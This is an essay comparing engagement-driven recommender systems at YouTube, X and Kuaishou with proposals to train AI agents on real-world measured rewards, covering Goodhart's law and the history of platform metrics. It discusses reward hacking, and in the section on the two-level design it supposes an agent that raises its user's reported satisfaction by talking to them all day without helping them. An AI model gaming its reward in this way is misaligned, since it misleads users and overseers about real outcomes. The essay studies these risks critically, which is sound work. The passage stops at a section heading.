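# What engagement-driven recommender systems tell us about AI agents rewarded by real-world measurements

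## What are grounded rewards, and why compare them with recommender systems?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as videos or posts, for each user. YouTube's homepage and Facebook's feed both run on one. These systems learn largely from engagement, which means measurable user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, and time spent watching. The companies behind them have spent more than a decade choosing which of these actions to optimize for, observing the results, and revising their choices.

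AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by taking actions, instead of only answering questions) may be heading the same way. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed training general agents on measurements of the real world, such as heart rate, exam results, sales or visits. They also argued that when a measurement is a bad target, feedback from people can often correct it. Recommender systems have already been through many rounds of such correction, affecting a very large number of people, so their history is evidence about how well it works.

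### Rewards, proxies and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts toward actions that tend to bring higher rewards. *A Rewarding Line of Work*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a neural network learning chess. The network gets a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing, and training reinforces or penalizes its moves accordingly. The reward doesn't show which moves were good, and a move may help only thirty turns later, so much of the difficulty is working out which earlier moves contributed to the result.

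The computing society ACM (2025) gave Sutton and Andrew Barto the 2024 Turing Award for developing the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning. Silver is best known for AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go in 2016. He has since left Google DeepMind to start a company called Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

Board games are an easy case because the reward, winning, is also what people want. Fitness, learning Spanish and spending an evening well have no such score, so the designer has to reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the difference between the proxy and the true goal the "proxy gap". The gap does no harm as long as the proxy ranks the options in the same order as the true goal would. When the rankings differ,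 training can drift toward options that score well but are worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he argued that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down once policymakers start using it to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the version most people now quote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

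This slogan is a bit too strong, since plenty of measures stay useful for a while after they become targets. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a measure and its goal can break, which can be illustrated with an exam.

The mildest is *regressional*. Suppose that M = G + noise, where M is the measure (an exam mark), G is the goal (how much Spanish a student knows), and the noise is luck on the day. Selecting the students with the highest marks then selects for both knowledge and luck. If knowledge and luck are independent and follow bell curves with equal spread, a student who scores ten points above the average mark is, on average, only five points above it in knowledge. This effect occurs with every inexact measure, but it is fairly benign because students with higher marks still tend to know more.

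The *extremal* kind is worse. Here optimization pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. People who walk more may be healthier across the ordinary range, but you can infer very little from this about someone who walks fifty thousand steps a day. *Causal* failures happen when somebody acts on the measure directly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher changes the grades, which raises M and leaves G where it was. *Adversarial* failures come from other people with goals of their own, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

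Which of these outcomes to expect depends partly on how common very large errors in the measure are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares the tail of the true goal, meaning how common very large values are, with the tail of the error. When the goal has the heavier tail, optimizing the proxy harder keeps improving the goal. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimizing harder first stops helping and then lowers the expected value of the goal even as the proxy rises. For a video site, the question is roughly whether the videos with the longest watch times have them because they are good or for some other reason.

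Manheim and Garrabrant point out that Goodhart effects become more important as more power goes into optimizing the proxy. So if a metric worked well for years under a weak optimizer, that is only limited evidence that it will work under a strong one.

### Why Silver and Sutton want measured consequences

Silver and Sutton still propose more optimization of measurements because they think current methods limit what agents can learn. Language models learn first from human text and then, often, from human ratings of their answers. The essay calls such ratings "human prejudgement", meaning that an expert decides whether the agent's proposal is good before anyone has found out what it does. An agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. If the doctor who rates a health agent's advice is wrong about sleep, the agent will learn the same mistake.

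Their alternative is a grounded reward, built from signals that arise in the world after the agent acts. They offer AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program, as an early sign of what learning from experience can do. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. It went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the first program to do so. (Proofs are close to chess in one respect: the system checks the very thing that the mathematician wants. Silver and Sutton themselves describe the real world as full of "seemingly ill-defined rewards".)

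Grounded rewards can include human feedback. A user can tell the agent whether the cake was tasty, how tiring the exercise was, or how much a headache hurts, and Silver and Sutton count all of these as grounded because the user is reporting a consequence. An expert who only reads the cake recipe and gives it seven out of ten is judging it in advance, so that rating is not grounded. By this standard, a survey that asks viewers about a video they have just watched provides a grounded signal.

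They expect such signals to be plentiful. Their list includes money (profit, sales, income, cost), bodily signals (hunger, health metrics, pleasure and pain), physical quantities like speed and energy consumption, and other measures such as exam results, error rates, climate metrics, yields and stocks. It also includes "visits" and "likes", which are familiar metrics on social networks.

In principle, a designer could build an agent around one signal. Silver and Sutton cite an earlier argument they made with two colleagues that a single reward may be enough to produce broad intelligence if the environment is complex enough, since even a simple goal can require many skills. But they accept that an agent that optimizes one signal does not look like a general-purpose assistant that people can steer, so they sketch a way to make the reward adjustable.

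### The two-level reward design

A user first states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness". A neural network, separate from the agent's own decision-making, then uses the agent's interactions with the user and the environment to compute the reward, which is a single number. For the fitness goal, this number might depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's exam results. In effect, the network selects and weights the signals based on the user's goal.

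The agent then does ordinary reinforcement learning on that number. It suggests a run or an earlier bedtime, sees how the signals change, and adjusts, and it can keep doing this for months. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long streams of experience, where a step that brings no immediate benefit, or even a short-term loss, may still help later.

Meanwhile, the user gives feedback, such as a satisfaction level, which fine-tunes the reward network. Suppose the network has put too much weight on steps, and the agent has started sending its user on walks at eleven at night. The step count and the reward both go up, but the user is tired and annoyed and reports low satisfaction. This feedback shifts the network's weight from steps toward sleep, and the agent stops the late walks because they no longer maximize its reward.

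Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization on two levels. At the lower level, the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward under the reward network's current weights. At the upper level, a slower process searches for the weights that lead to the best feedback from the user. The attraction is that people supply only a little data, while the agent does a great deal of learning without them.

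Silver and Sutton write in a footnote that one may also view the human feedback as the agent's single overall objective, with the adjustable reward as a means of maximizing it. If so, the design still has a fixed target, reported satisfaction, which is itself a proxy. A person can be satisfied with a fitness plan that is doing nothing, or dissatisfied with one that works, and an agent that talks to its user all day can raise reported satisfaction without improving the user's fitness. User feedback can catch mistakes in the adjustable reward only where the user notices them and minds.

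### The claim that errors can be corrected

Silver and Sutton argue that this design helps with safety because misaligned reward functions "can often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". Their example is the thought experiment in which an AI that maximizes paperclips turns the whole planet into them. They say that if the AI's reward were adjustable, signs of human concern would change it before the paperclips used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with the way people set goals for each other and revise them when they see somebody game the system or neglect long-term well-being. They add that, as with human goal-setting, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

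The essay acknowledges that learning from experience will increase certain risks, that agents acting on their own over long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that more research is needed. Critics, including Steven Byrnes in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, think this understates the problem.

Still, the claim is reasonable, since people often correct bad targets. But the correction has to arrive while the error is still small, and theory gives some grounds for concern about that. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures in bits how much information a proxy reward carries about the true one. It proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing the expected proxy will bring about catastrophe unless the number of bits is astronomical. It also proves a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' law: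 however few the bits, there is some proxy with which an agent can improve on the present state, provided its capabilities are constrained enough. In the two-level design, user feedback can be seen as a way of supplying more bits. Neither theorem settles whether it supplies them fast enough for an agent that is also becoming more capable. That is partly an empirical question, and recommender platforms offer evidence on it.

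### The same parts on a platform

Nobody designed YouTube or Facebook from Silver and Sutton's essay, which came much later. But the parts line up quite well.

| Two-level reward design | Platform |
|---|---|
| Grounded signals, such as heart rate or exam results | Logs of behaviour: clicks, watch time, likes, shares, visits |
| Network that turns signals into one reward | Formula that turns predictions about an item into one ranking score |
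| Agent that maximizes the reward | Recommender system that chooses and orders items |
| Satisfaction that the user reports | Surveys, star ratings, "not interested" buttons |
| Feedback fine-tunes the reward network | Engineers change the formula after seeing its results |

The last row is the outer loop, the slower process that changes the objective after seeing its effects. In the essay, an algorithm could run this loop, but on platforms people have mostly run it through meetings. Changes can therefore be slow, and they may reflect the motives of the people making them.

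YouTube is a good case to check the table against, because the company has described its own system. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube lists the signals as clicks, watch time, survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes, and puts the total at more than 80 billion pieces of information a day. It also sketches the outer loop. Engineers learned in 2011 that a click does not mean a person watched the video, and added watch time in 2012. They then concluded that watch time was not enough, since people sometimes regret what they watch. So they added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watch time".

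Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube used the answers it does get to train a model that predicts how everyone else would have responded. It checks the predictions against answers held back from training. This is close to the essay's idea that a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of automatic learning. It also has the complication from the essay's footnote, because ranking videos by predicted survey answers makes the feedback part of the objective rather than only an outside check on it.

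The weights also vary by user, as they would in the essay's reward network. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, YouTube's Beaupré explains that no signal has a constant weight across people, or even for one person at different times. Watch time may count for more on a television, and a like or dislike for more on a phone, where pressing the button is easier. Beaupré also gives a small example of the outer loop. Viewers said in surveys that they saw the same recommendation too often, so the team ran experiments with hard limits on repetition. Researchers have also tried to automate some of this work. Microsoft's *Inferring rewards through interaction* (2023) presents a method for a recommender system to learn a personalized reward from each user's interactions, instead of using one that engineers write by hand.

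The comparison is inexact in places. A YouTube viewer never types in a goal like "help me learn Spanish", so the company has to guess at one or supply its own. Because it sells advertising, the company also has reasons to care about watch time that its viewers don't share. And a recommender system picks from existing videos, whereas an agent can write, buy, schedule and persuade.

YouTube's handling of news and information contradicts the essay more directly. YouTube notes that somebody may report being very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but it does not want to recommend them. For these topics it therefore has human evaluators assess videos and channels against written guidelines, trains a model to extend their assessments to the whole site, and gives the results priority over engagement and surveys. In Silver and Sutton's terms this is prejudgement. YouTube has more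 grounded signals than almost any other company, including satisfaction reports, and still decided that for some topics it needed experts to judge the content in advance.

That one decision at one company does not show that grounded rewards fail, but it suggests what to look for in the longer record. Silver and Sutton expect some metrics to be bad and claim that they can be corrected, so a bad metric alone is not evidence against their claim. The claim would gain support if, in case after case, feedback exposed the flaw, someone changed the formula in reasonable time, and users were better off afterwards. A platform that kept replacing one flawed metric with another would be evidence against it, as would one whose staff saw the problem clearly in the surveys but left the formula unchanged.

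## How does a platform turn clicks and watch time into an objective?

A platform builds its objective by deciding how much to reward each user action it logs, and the app's layout partly determines which actions there are to log. *KuaiRand* (2022), a paper about viewing data from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, describes two kinds of screen. On one, users scroll past thumbnails and tap the video they want, so a click is good evidence of interest. On the other, videos play automatically without a click, and the useful signals are how long someone watches before swiping away, likes, follows and visits to the author's profile.

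Next, the platform trains models on the log to predict what a particular user would do with a particular item. One model output might be the probability of a click, another the probability of a like, another the expected minutes of viewing. A formula called the value function then combines these predictions into one score (reinforcement learning uses the same term for something else):

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × expected minutes watched + …

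The models learn the probabilities from data, but the log contains nothing about how many likes a minute of viewing is worth. So somebody has to choose the weights, w₁, w₂ and so on. The platform then scores the candidate items and shows those with the highest scores.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes this weighted sum as the typical core of a ranking algorithm, though the full version often has hundreds more terms. The paper came out of a daylong workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven large platforms, so some of it is insiders' testimony that is hard to check or to get anywhere else.

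### Three videos

Suppose a platform has three videos to choose from and its models make the predictions below. The "chance of a high rating" is the chance that a viewer who clicks would give the video four or five stars.

| Video | Click probability | Minutes watched per click | Chance of a high rating | Expected minutes | Expected minutes × chance of a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
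| B | 0.10 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.08 | 12 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.29 |

With the same users and videos, the top video depends on what the platform ranks by. Ranking by clicks puts A first. Ranking by expected watch time puts C first, at 0.08 × 12 = 0.96 minutes. Ranking by the last column, a rough version of YouTube's valued watch time, puts B first, at 0.42.

No weighted sum of clicks and watch time ranks B first. B beats A only if a click counts for less than four minutes of watch time, and it beats C only if a click counts for more than eighteen. Capping the credit for any video at six minutes would put B on top, but only because C happens to be long. The same cap would push a twelve-minute video that everyone loved far down the ranking. To rank B first for the right reason, the formula has to include information about what viewers thought of the videos.

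Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward has the same limit. Even if user feedback changes the weights a lot, it may not fix the problem when none of the signals tracks what is missing.

### The weights that Twitter and X published

Most platforms keep their weights secret. The main exception is Twitter (now X), which published part of its ranking code in March 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, which walks through that code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, which covers the code as first published, Messing says a reply counts as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answers counts as much as 75.

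The readings may differ because the company revised the weights soon after the release. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, Twitter's engineers said the first set was left over from Jack Dorsey's time in charge, so the company had apparently published the wrong version of its own objective.

In January 2026 X released the code of a new system. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that the release showed the system's structure but not how it weighs different content. X published the working weights on August 13, Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Hutchinson's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) quotes a statement in which X said the aim was to let users check for themselves whether it was holding back their posts.

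*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post, traces a single request through the August code. X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model called Phoenix makes about sixty predictions, including whether the user will like it, reply, copy the link, mute the author or report the post. The system multiplies each prediction by its own weight and adds up the results to score the post. It keeps the 50 highest-scoring posts and shows 35, leaving spares in case later checks remove some.

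Here is a small version of the sum. The weights are X's from August 2026, and the probabilities are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 |
| **Score** | | | **0.028** |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula multiplies each weight by the probability that this viewer will take the action, and doesn't count the reports or likes the post already has. Some people misread the weights when they came out, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large for the prediction to affect the score noticeably. In this example, if the chance of a report rose from one in ten thousand to three in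 ten thousand, the score would fall below zero, and X would rank the post beneath every post with a positive score. Because a weight partly adjusts for how often people take an action, its size is a poor guide to how much the company cares about that action.

X then adjusts the scores in ways that have little to do with predicted engagement. An author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. Another step spreads out similar posts. These rules reflect people's judgements about what a good feed looks like, made before any user responds to it.

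The 2026 releases also let outsiders watch the outer loop. In July X began to favour posts from mutual followers (people who follow each other), as Hutchinson reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (2026). The code does this by raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 for a mutual's original posts. The change therefore does very little for a mutual's post unless the model predicts that the user is likely to reply to it.

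In a weighted sum, the ratios between weights matter most. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's outsider reading of each release, reports that the weight on "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December, and describes this as a heavier penalty. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes to about 79. It rose relative to a mutual's reply, whose weight stayed at 20.

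Mick also describes new labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. One of the switches for this rule is not in the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the rule is live. The rule looks like a response to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, since the formula rewarded replies and some users therefore wrote posts to attract them.

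X has also changed how it treats viewing time. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed the fact that the platform apparently didn't predict whether a user would pause on a tweet. Rewarding pauses, it argued, would promote "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". The August 2026 formula gives 0.004 points for each predicted second of viewing. In October Musk said that X was working on better predictions of viewing time and of which posts people read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X has not explained how much weight these predictions will have relative to the existing signals. Reading to the end is probably a better sign of interest than a pause, but rewarding it could also promote content that people can't help rubbernecking.

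### Testing a change

Engineers usually evaluate a new formula or model with an A/B test. They assign some users at random to the new version, leave others on the old one, and compare the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck is very likely due to the change.

*KuaiFormer* (2024) shows how small a gain a platform can count as a success. The paper describes a model that picks candidate videos for Kuaishou. In a week-long test on 10% of users in the app's three largest settings, the model raised watch time by 0.36%, 0.13% and 0.41%. Kuaishou has 400 million daily users and regards an improvement of about 0.1% as satisfactory. The paper calls the test one of the company's most significant of its kind in 2024 and concludes that the model improves "user engagement and satisfaction". The evidence for satisfaction is rather weak, since the test mostly measured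 watch time and actions such as likes, follows and comments.

A week is enough to detect a change in watch time, but too short to show much about what happens over a year. To measure longer-term effects, platforms use a holdout, a random group of users who stay on an old version for months while everyone else gets the new features.

### Four meanings of "maximize"

Cunningham and colleagues point out that saying a platform "maximizes engagement" could mean four different things, because a company uses metrics at four levels.

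A platform has objectives at several levels. At the lowest level, a ranking formula maximizes a weighted sum of predictions every time someone opens the app. At the next level, a team runs a launch test, usually for one or two weeks, and looks at changes in clicks, posts seen or quality before deciding whether to release a feature. Teams also have goals for six to twelve months, which the company checks against a holdout group. The highest level is company-wide goals, such as daily active users, revenue, or how often people see posts that break the rules.

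Suppose an engineer raises the weight on comments, perhaps believing that people who get comments come back more often. The formula now favours posts that people will probably comment on, but that doesn't mean the company's goal is more comments. In the launch test, comments and posts seen might both rise, but a year later the holdout might show that slightly fewer people open the app each day. Whether the company "maximizes comments" depends on whether one means the formula, the launch test or the company's long-term goal.

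The levels can even conflict. Facebook once removed many of the quality terms, including the ones that push down clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A team that relied on a two-week test would probably have concluded that the quality terms were reducing engagement, and might have dropped them.

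The three levels above the ranking formula make up the platform's outer loop. In Silver and Sutton's design, the upper level maximizes the user's own feedback, whereas the typical metrics that Cunningham and colleagues list for a platform's upper levels are visits, clicks, revenue and quality scores. Survey answers can enter the formula, and many platforms use them, but the company may still judge the result by whether people come back. The outer loop can therefore work reliably and still correct the formula toward something users never asked for.

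### Does engagement ranking raise use?

Ranking the feed on Twitter substantially increased the number of posts people saw. In 2016 the company began keeping a group of users on a mostly chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis which found that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than people with the ranked feed.

Some of that difference may come from other parts of the system. The ordinary Twitter feed used many terms besides predicted engagement, and the chronological one still had some quality filters. The comparison also leaves out any effect on what people chose to post. But the difference fits with results elsewhere. When Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found larger drops.

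In a post about its ranking models published by TensorFlow (2019), Twitter also wrote that both metrics and surveys showed people were more satisfied when the best tweets came first, and that they were more likely to return. Twitter had an obvious incentive to believe this, but a feed sorted by predicted interest probably does have some benefit for readers, since a chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most.

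### Why it is hard to find the weights that bring people back

A company that mostly cares about retention would like to know which weights maximize it, but Cunningham and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to find those weights.

Experiments are the cleanest method, but they are slow and need a great many people. Suppose half of all users open the app on a given day, and a new weight raises that share by 0.1 percentage points. By the standard sample-size formula, a test needs about four million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It also has to run long enough for habits to shift. Sixty weights with only three candidate values each give 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, possible formulas, so a company can test only a small fraction of them.

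The alternative is to search existing logs for actions that correlate with coming back. These estimates are precise because the logs are so large, but they may still be wrong. For example, people who write long comments probably return more often than people who don't. Commenting may draw them in, or they may already have liked the site and would have returned anyway. In the second case, giving comments more weight won't improve retention. Engineers can adjust only for the differences between users that they have measured.

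So companies partly rely on rules of thumb. Workshop participants said that longer, more effortful or more deliberate actions tend to matter more for retention: a long comment more than a short one, a repost with text more than a bare repost, a bookmark more than a passing glance. X's weights fit this pattern, since copying a link has forty times the weight of a like, although copying is also rarer.

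### From prediction to reinforcement learning

Everything in the weighted sum so far is a prediction about how a user will respond to one item. Such a system is called "myopic" because it may pick the video with the best immediate response even if people tend to close the app afterwards.

Reinforcement learning can take the rest of the session into account. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, present a Google method called SlateQ that estimates the long-term value of an item:

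long-term value = engagement now + γ × expected value of what follows

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Suppose a user who clicks video C watches for twelve minutes and then leaves, while a user who clicks video B watches for six minutes and then typically watches ten minutes more. With γ at 0.9, C is worth 12 and B is worth 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15, so the system now ranks B above C, even without data showing that viewers would rate B more highly.

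YouTube recommends several videos at once, called a slate, and the value of each video depends on the others shown with it. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten videos from a thousand, far too many to learn about separately. SlateQ avoids this problem by assuming that the user picks at most one video from the slate, and that what happens next depends on the video picked. It can then calculate the value of a slate by multiplying each video's long-term value by the chance that the user picks it and adding up the results, so it only has to learn values for single videos.

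Ie and colleagues tested SlateQ on YouTube's homepage and reported significantly more engagement than with myopic recommendations. They used a cautious form of reinforcement learning, which estimated long-term values under the existing recommender and then improved on that recommender by one step. The system mostly looked ahead within a session. Its reward was still engagement, and looking further ahead doesn't make engagement a better target.

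Kuaishou went further and made retention itself the target. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) explain that this is difficult because a user decides whether to come back after seeing many videos, so it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributed. The reward also arrives late, and it is noisy and biased. Someone may open the app on Tuesday because a friend sent a link, or stay away because of an exam, regardless of what the app recommended on Monday. Cai and colleagues still report that their method, RLUR, improved retention in live tests, and that Kuaishou launched it fully and saw consistent gains in retention and daily active users.

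By contrast, the formula X published in 2026 is the older, predictive kind, with weights that people type into a configuration file. The agents Silver and Sutton have in mind would be closer to RLUR, since they would learn over months from delayed results. RLUR also changes how the four levels relate. With a predictive formula, a company can notice that comments are up while daily users are down and conclude that something is wrong with the weights. If the algorithm maximizes retention directly, that warning mostly disappears, because the ranking system is now optimized for the company's own goal. Users may still come back without being glad they did, and a company has to measure something other than retention to detect this.

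## What happened when YouTube replaced clicks with watch time?

When YouTube started building its recommender system in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and put the top ones on one "Trending" page. Someone who came for cooking videos would find sports and music. Cristos Goodrow, who later ran the system, recalls in his 2021 account for YouTube that few people watched those videos. Most viewing came from searches and links shared on other sites.

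When Goodrow took over search and recommendations in early 2011, the team cared most about views. It trained a machine-learning system to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply. At first this felt like success, Goodrow said in an interview for Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Then the team noticed that people were moving from video to video without finishing them. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a thumbnail of a punch, get a man in his living room talking about the punch, and click on another video. A viewer who needed five clicks to find the fight added five times as many views as one who found it on the first click.

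### The argument for watch time

In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders under the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". *Stretch*, a chapter he wrote with Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, describes the dispute that followed. It appears in the investor John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). Many people at Google disliked the idea because a search engine is supposed to send its users elsewhere as quickly as possible. The change would also cost money at first, because YouTube showed ads only before a video started and people would start fewer videos.

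Goodrow gave the example of a user who asks YouTube how to tie a bow tie. One video is a minute long and teaches it quickly and precisely. The other lasts ten minutes and is full of jokes, and the viewer may or may not be able to tie a bow tie by the end. The Google Search people wanted to rank the first video on top, and Goodrow wanted the second. He argued that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video.

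Goodrow allowed that people who only want the knot will choose the short video. But whether the others are happier after seven minutes is a question of fact, not of definition, and YouTube could have asked them. The example is also awkwardly close to Silver and Sutton's design, in which a user states a goal and the system picks signals to match it. The obvious grounded signal for this goal is whether the user manages to tie the bow tie. YouTube couldn't observe that, but it could measure how long people watched.

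Goodrow won the argument after six months. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, which announced the change in March 2012, compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped past it. The new version went live on March 15. Goodrow told Business Insider that "everyone was about to go into therapy" when views fell by about 20% in a day.

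A better system could produce fewer views if many of the old ones were failed attempts to find something, and Goodrow's data showed that just as many people were visiting the site as before. Average watch time reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier, though we can't tell from this comparison how much of the rise came from the switch. Cunningham and colleagues also credit the switch with a long-term increase in retention, citing Goodrow's 2021 post. But the post reports only the fall in views and the company's belief that viewers would get more value, so the public evidence on retention is mostly that the number of visitors didn't fall.

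A few months after the switch, YouTube told creators that viewers watching more "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". It also said that the system now favoured videos that led to longer sessions, counting the next video people watched and any after it. Five years later Goodrow (2017), in *You know what's cool?*, still presented viewing time as a better guide than views to whether somebody "really enjoyed" a video. That is very likely true, since views had been such a poor guide, but it doesn't follow that a person who watches for three hours is happier than one who watches for one. YouTube also earned more from the three hours, which was a good reason to look for evidence of happiness beyond watch time.

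### A billion hours a day

In November 2012 YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the existing level. Watch time was now the company's main goal as well as the main term in its ranking. Wojcicki and Goodrow write that from then on "we never did anything without measuring impact on watch time". Goodrow told his boss he would resign if they missed the deadline.

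Wojcicki calls the goal "a religion" and says she worried that it could do harm if nobody managed it properly. One of her concerns was about how the number breaks down:

daily watch time = number of daily viewers × average time per viewer

YouTube could reach a billion hours by attracting new people or, in her example, by getting teenage boys to watch twice as much. Both would count equally toward the metric. Her team's research suggested that new viewers offered more room to grow, and advertisers wanted new viewers too, so in this case YouTube had business reasons to prefer the healthier option.

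By 2016 the engineers were looking for changes that might add as little as 0.2% to watch time, and they found around 150 that year. If each had added exactly 0.2%, the total increase would have been about 35%. The effects of a flaw in the metric could easily have built up the same way, through changes that each looked small.

YouTube reached the goal in October 2016. The following March, someone at a conference asked Paul Covington, a Google engineer who had co-written a paper on YouTube's recommender, how the team decided what to aim for. He said that the product division names a metric, "and then we go and increase it". *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a 2019 Bloomberg investigation published in the Daily Herald, describes the exchange and draws on interviews with more than twenty current and recent employees. One former senior manager said of the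 push to hit the targets, "I don't know if we really picked up our heads." YouTube disputes that it put engagement above everything else.

### How creators adapted

People who made misleading videos lost much of their audience, as YouTube had intended. One had quit a job to make such videos and phoned Goodrow, upset about the mortgage.

Other creators tried to work out what the new system rewarded and came to opposite conclusions. Some shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this wouldn't work. Its guidance, quoted by Cartoon Brew, compared a six-minute video that people watch 55% of with a three-minute video that people watch to the end. The two get about the same viewing time, 3.3 and 3 minutes. YouTube preferred the first in this example because its viewers watched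 20 minutes of YouTube in total, compared with 10 for the second.

Some kinds of video cost much less to make per minute than others. The animator Ross O'Donovan argued that the switch to watch time would squeeze out independent animation. Simon's Cat, one of the most successful animated channels, had uploaded about 70 minutes of video in six years, while Game Grumps, a channel that O'Donovan also worked on, produced 30 minutes a day. Cartoon Brew couldn't establish whether YouTube made any allowance for animation. If it didn't, the switch had a serious side effect that an ordinary A/B test would have missed. Both groups of viewers in such a test choose from the same stock of videos, so if animators give up, their videos disappear for both groups and comparing the groups doesn't reveal the loss.

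There is some evidence that videos got longer. *Web Video in Numbers* (2017) reports that the median length had risen in recent years on YouTube but fallen slightly on Vimeo, a rival site. This counts against explanations that would apply to both sites, such as faster internet connections. But YouTube's ad rules also gave creators a reason to make longer videos. In *YouNiverse*, Horta Ribeiro and West (2020) examined 72.9 million videos from English-language channels and found that lengths clustered around three minutes and around ten. They suggest that the second cluster may reflect a rule that let creators place several ads in a video longer than ten minutes. Their totals imply an average of about 24 minutes for gaming videos and 10 for entertainment, but gaming videos might be long under any ranking formula, so these figures can't show how much the recommender contributed.

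### Two accounts of the tabloid demotion

In 2015, while pushing for a billion hours, YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Wojcicki and Goodrow give the example of "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove.

YouTube insiders have given two accounts of the effect on watch time. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of Doerr's book, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. In his 2021 post, Goodrow reports a gain of 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos, and does not mention the early loss.

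Both accounts could be right. If the 0.5% gain is an average over the whole two and a half months, and the first three weeks averaged a 0.5% loss, then the remaining eight weeks must have averaged a gain of about 0.9%. Or the 0.5% figure may have originally described the loss, and people retelling the story attached it to the gain. YouTube has not published the data, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

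The accounts agree that watch time ended up higher, but the book's account is more useful because it includes the initial dip. A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have counted against the change, much as a short test at Facebook would have counted against its quality terms. YouTube went ahead because people there thought the videos were bad for viewers, and the metric improved later. This is fairly encouraging evidence that people can correct a flawed objective, although the correction came from staff who were willing to accept a drop in the number they had promised to raise.

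### Asking viewers whether they were satisfied

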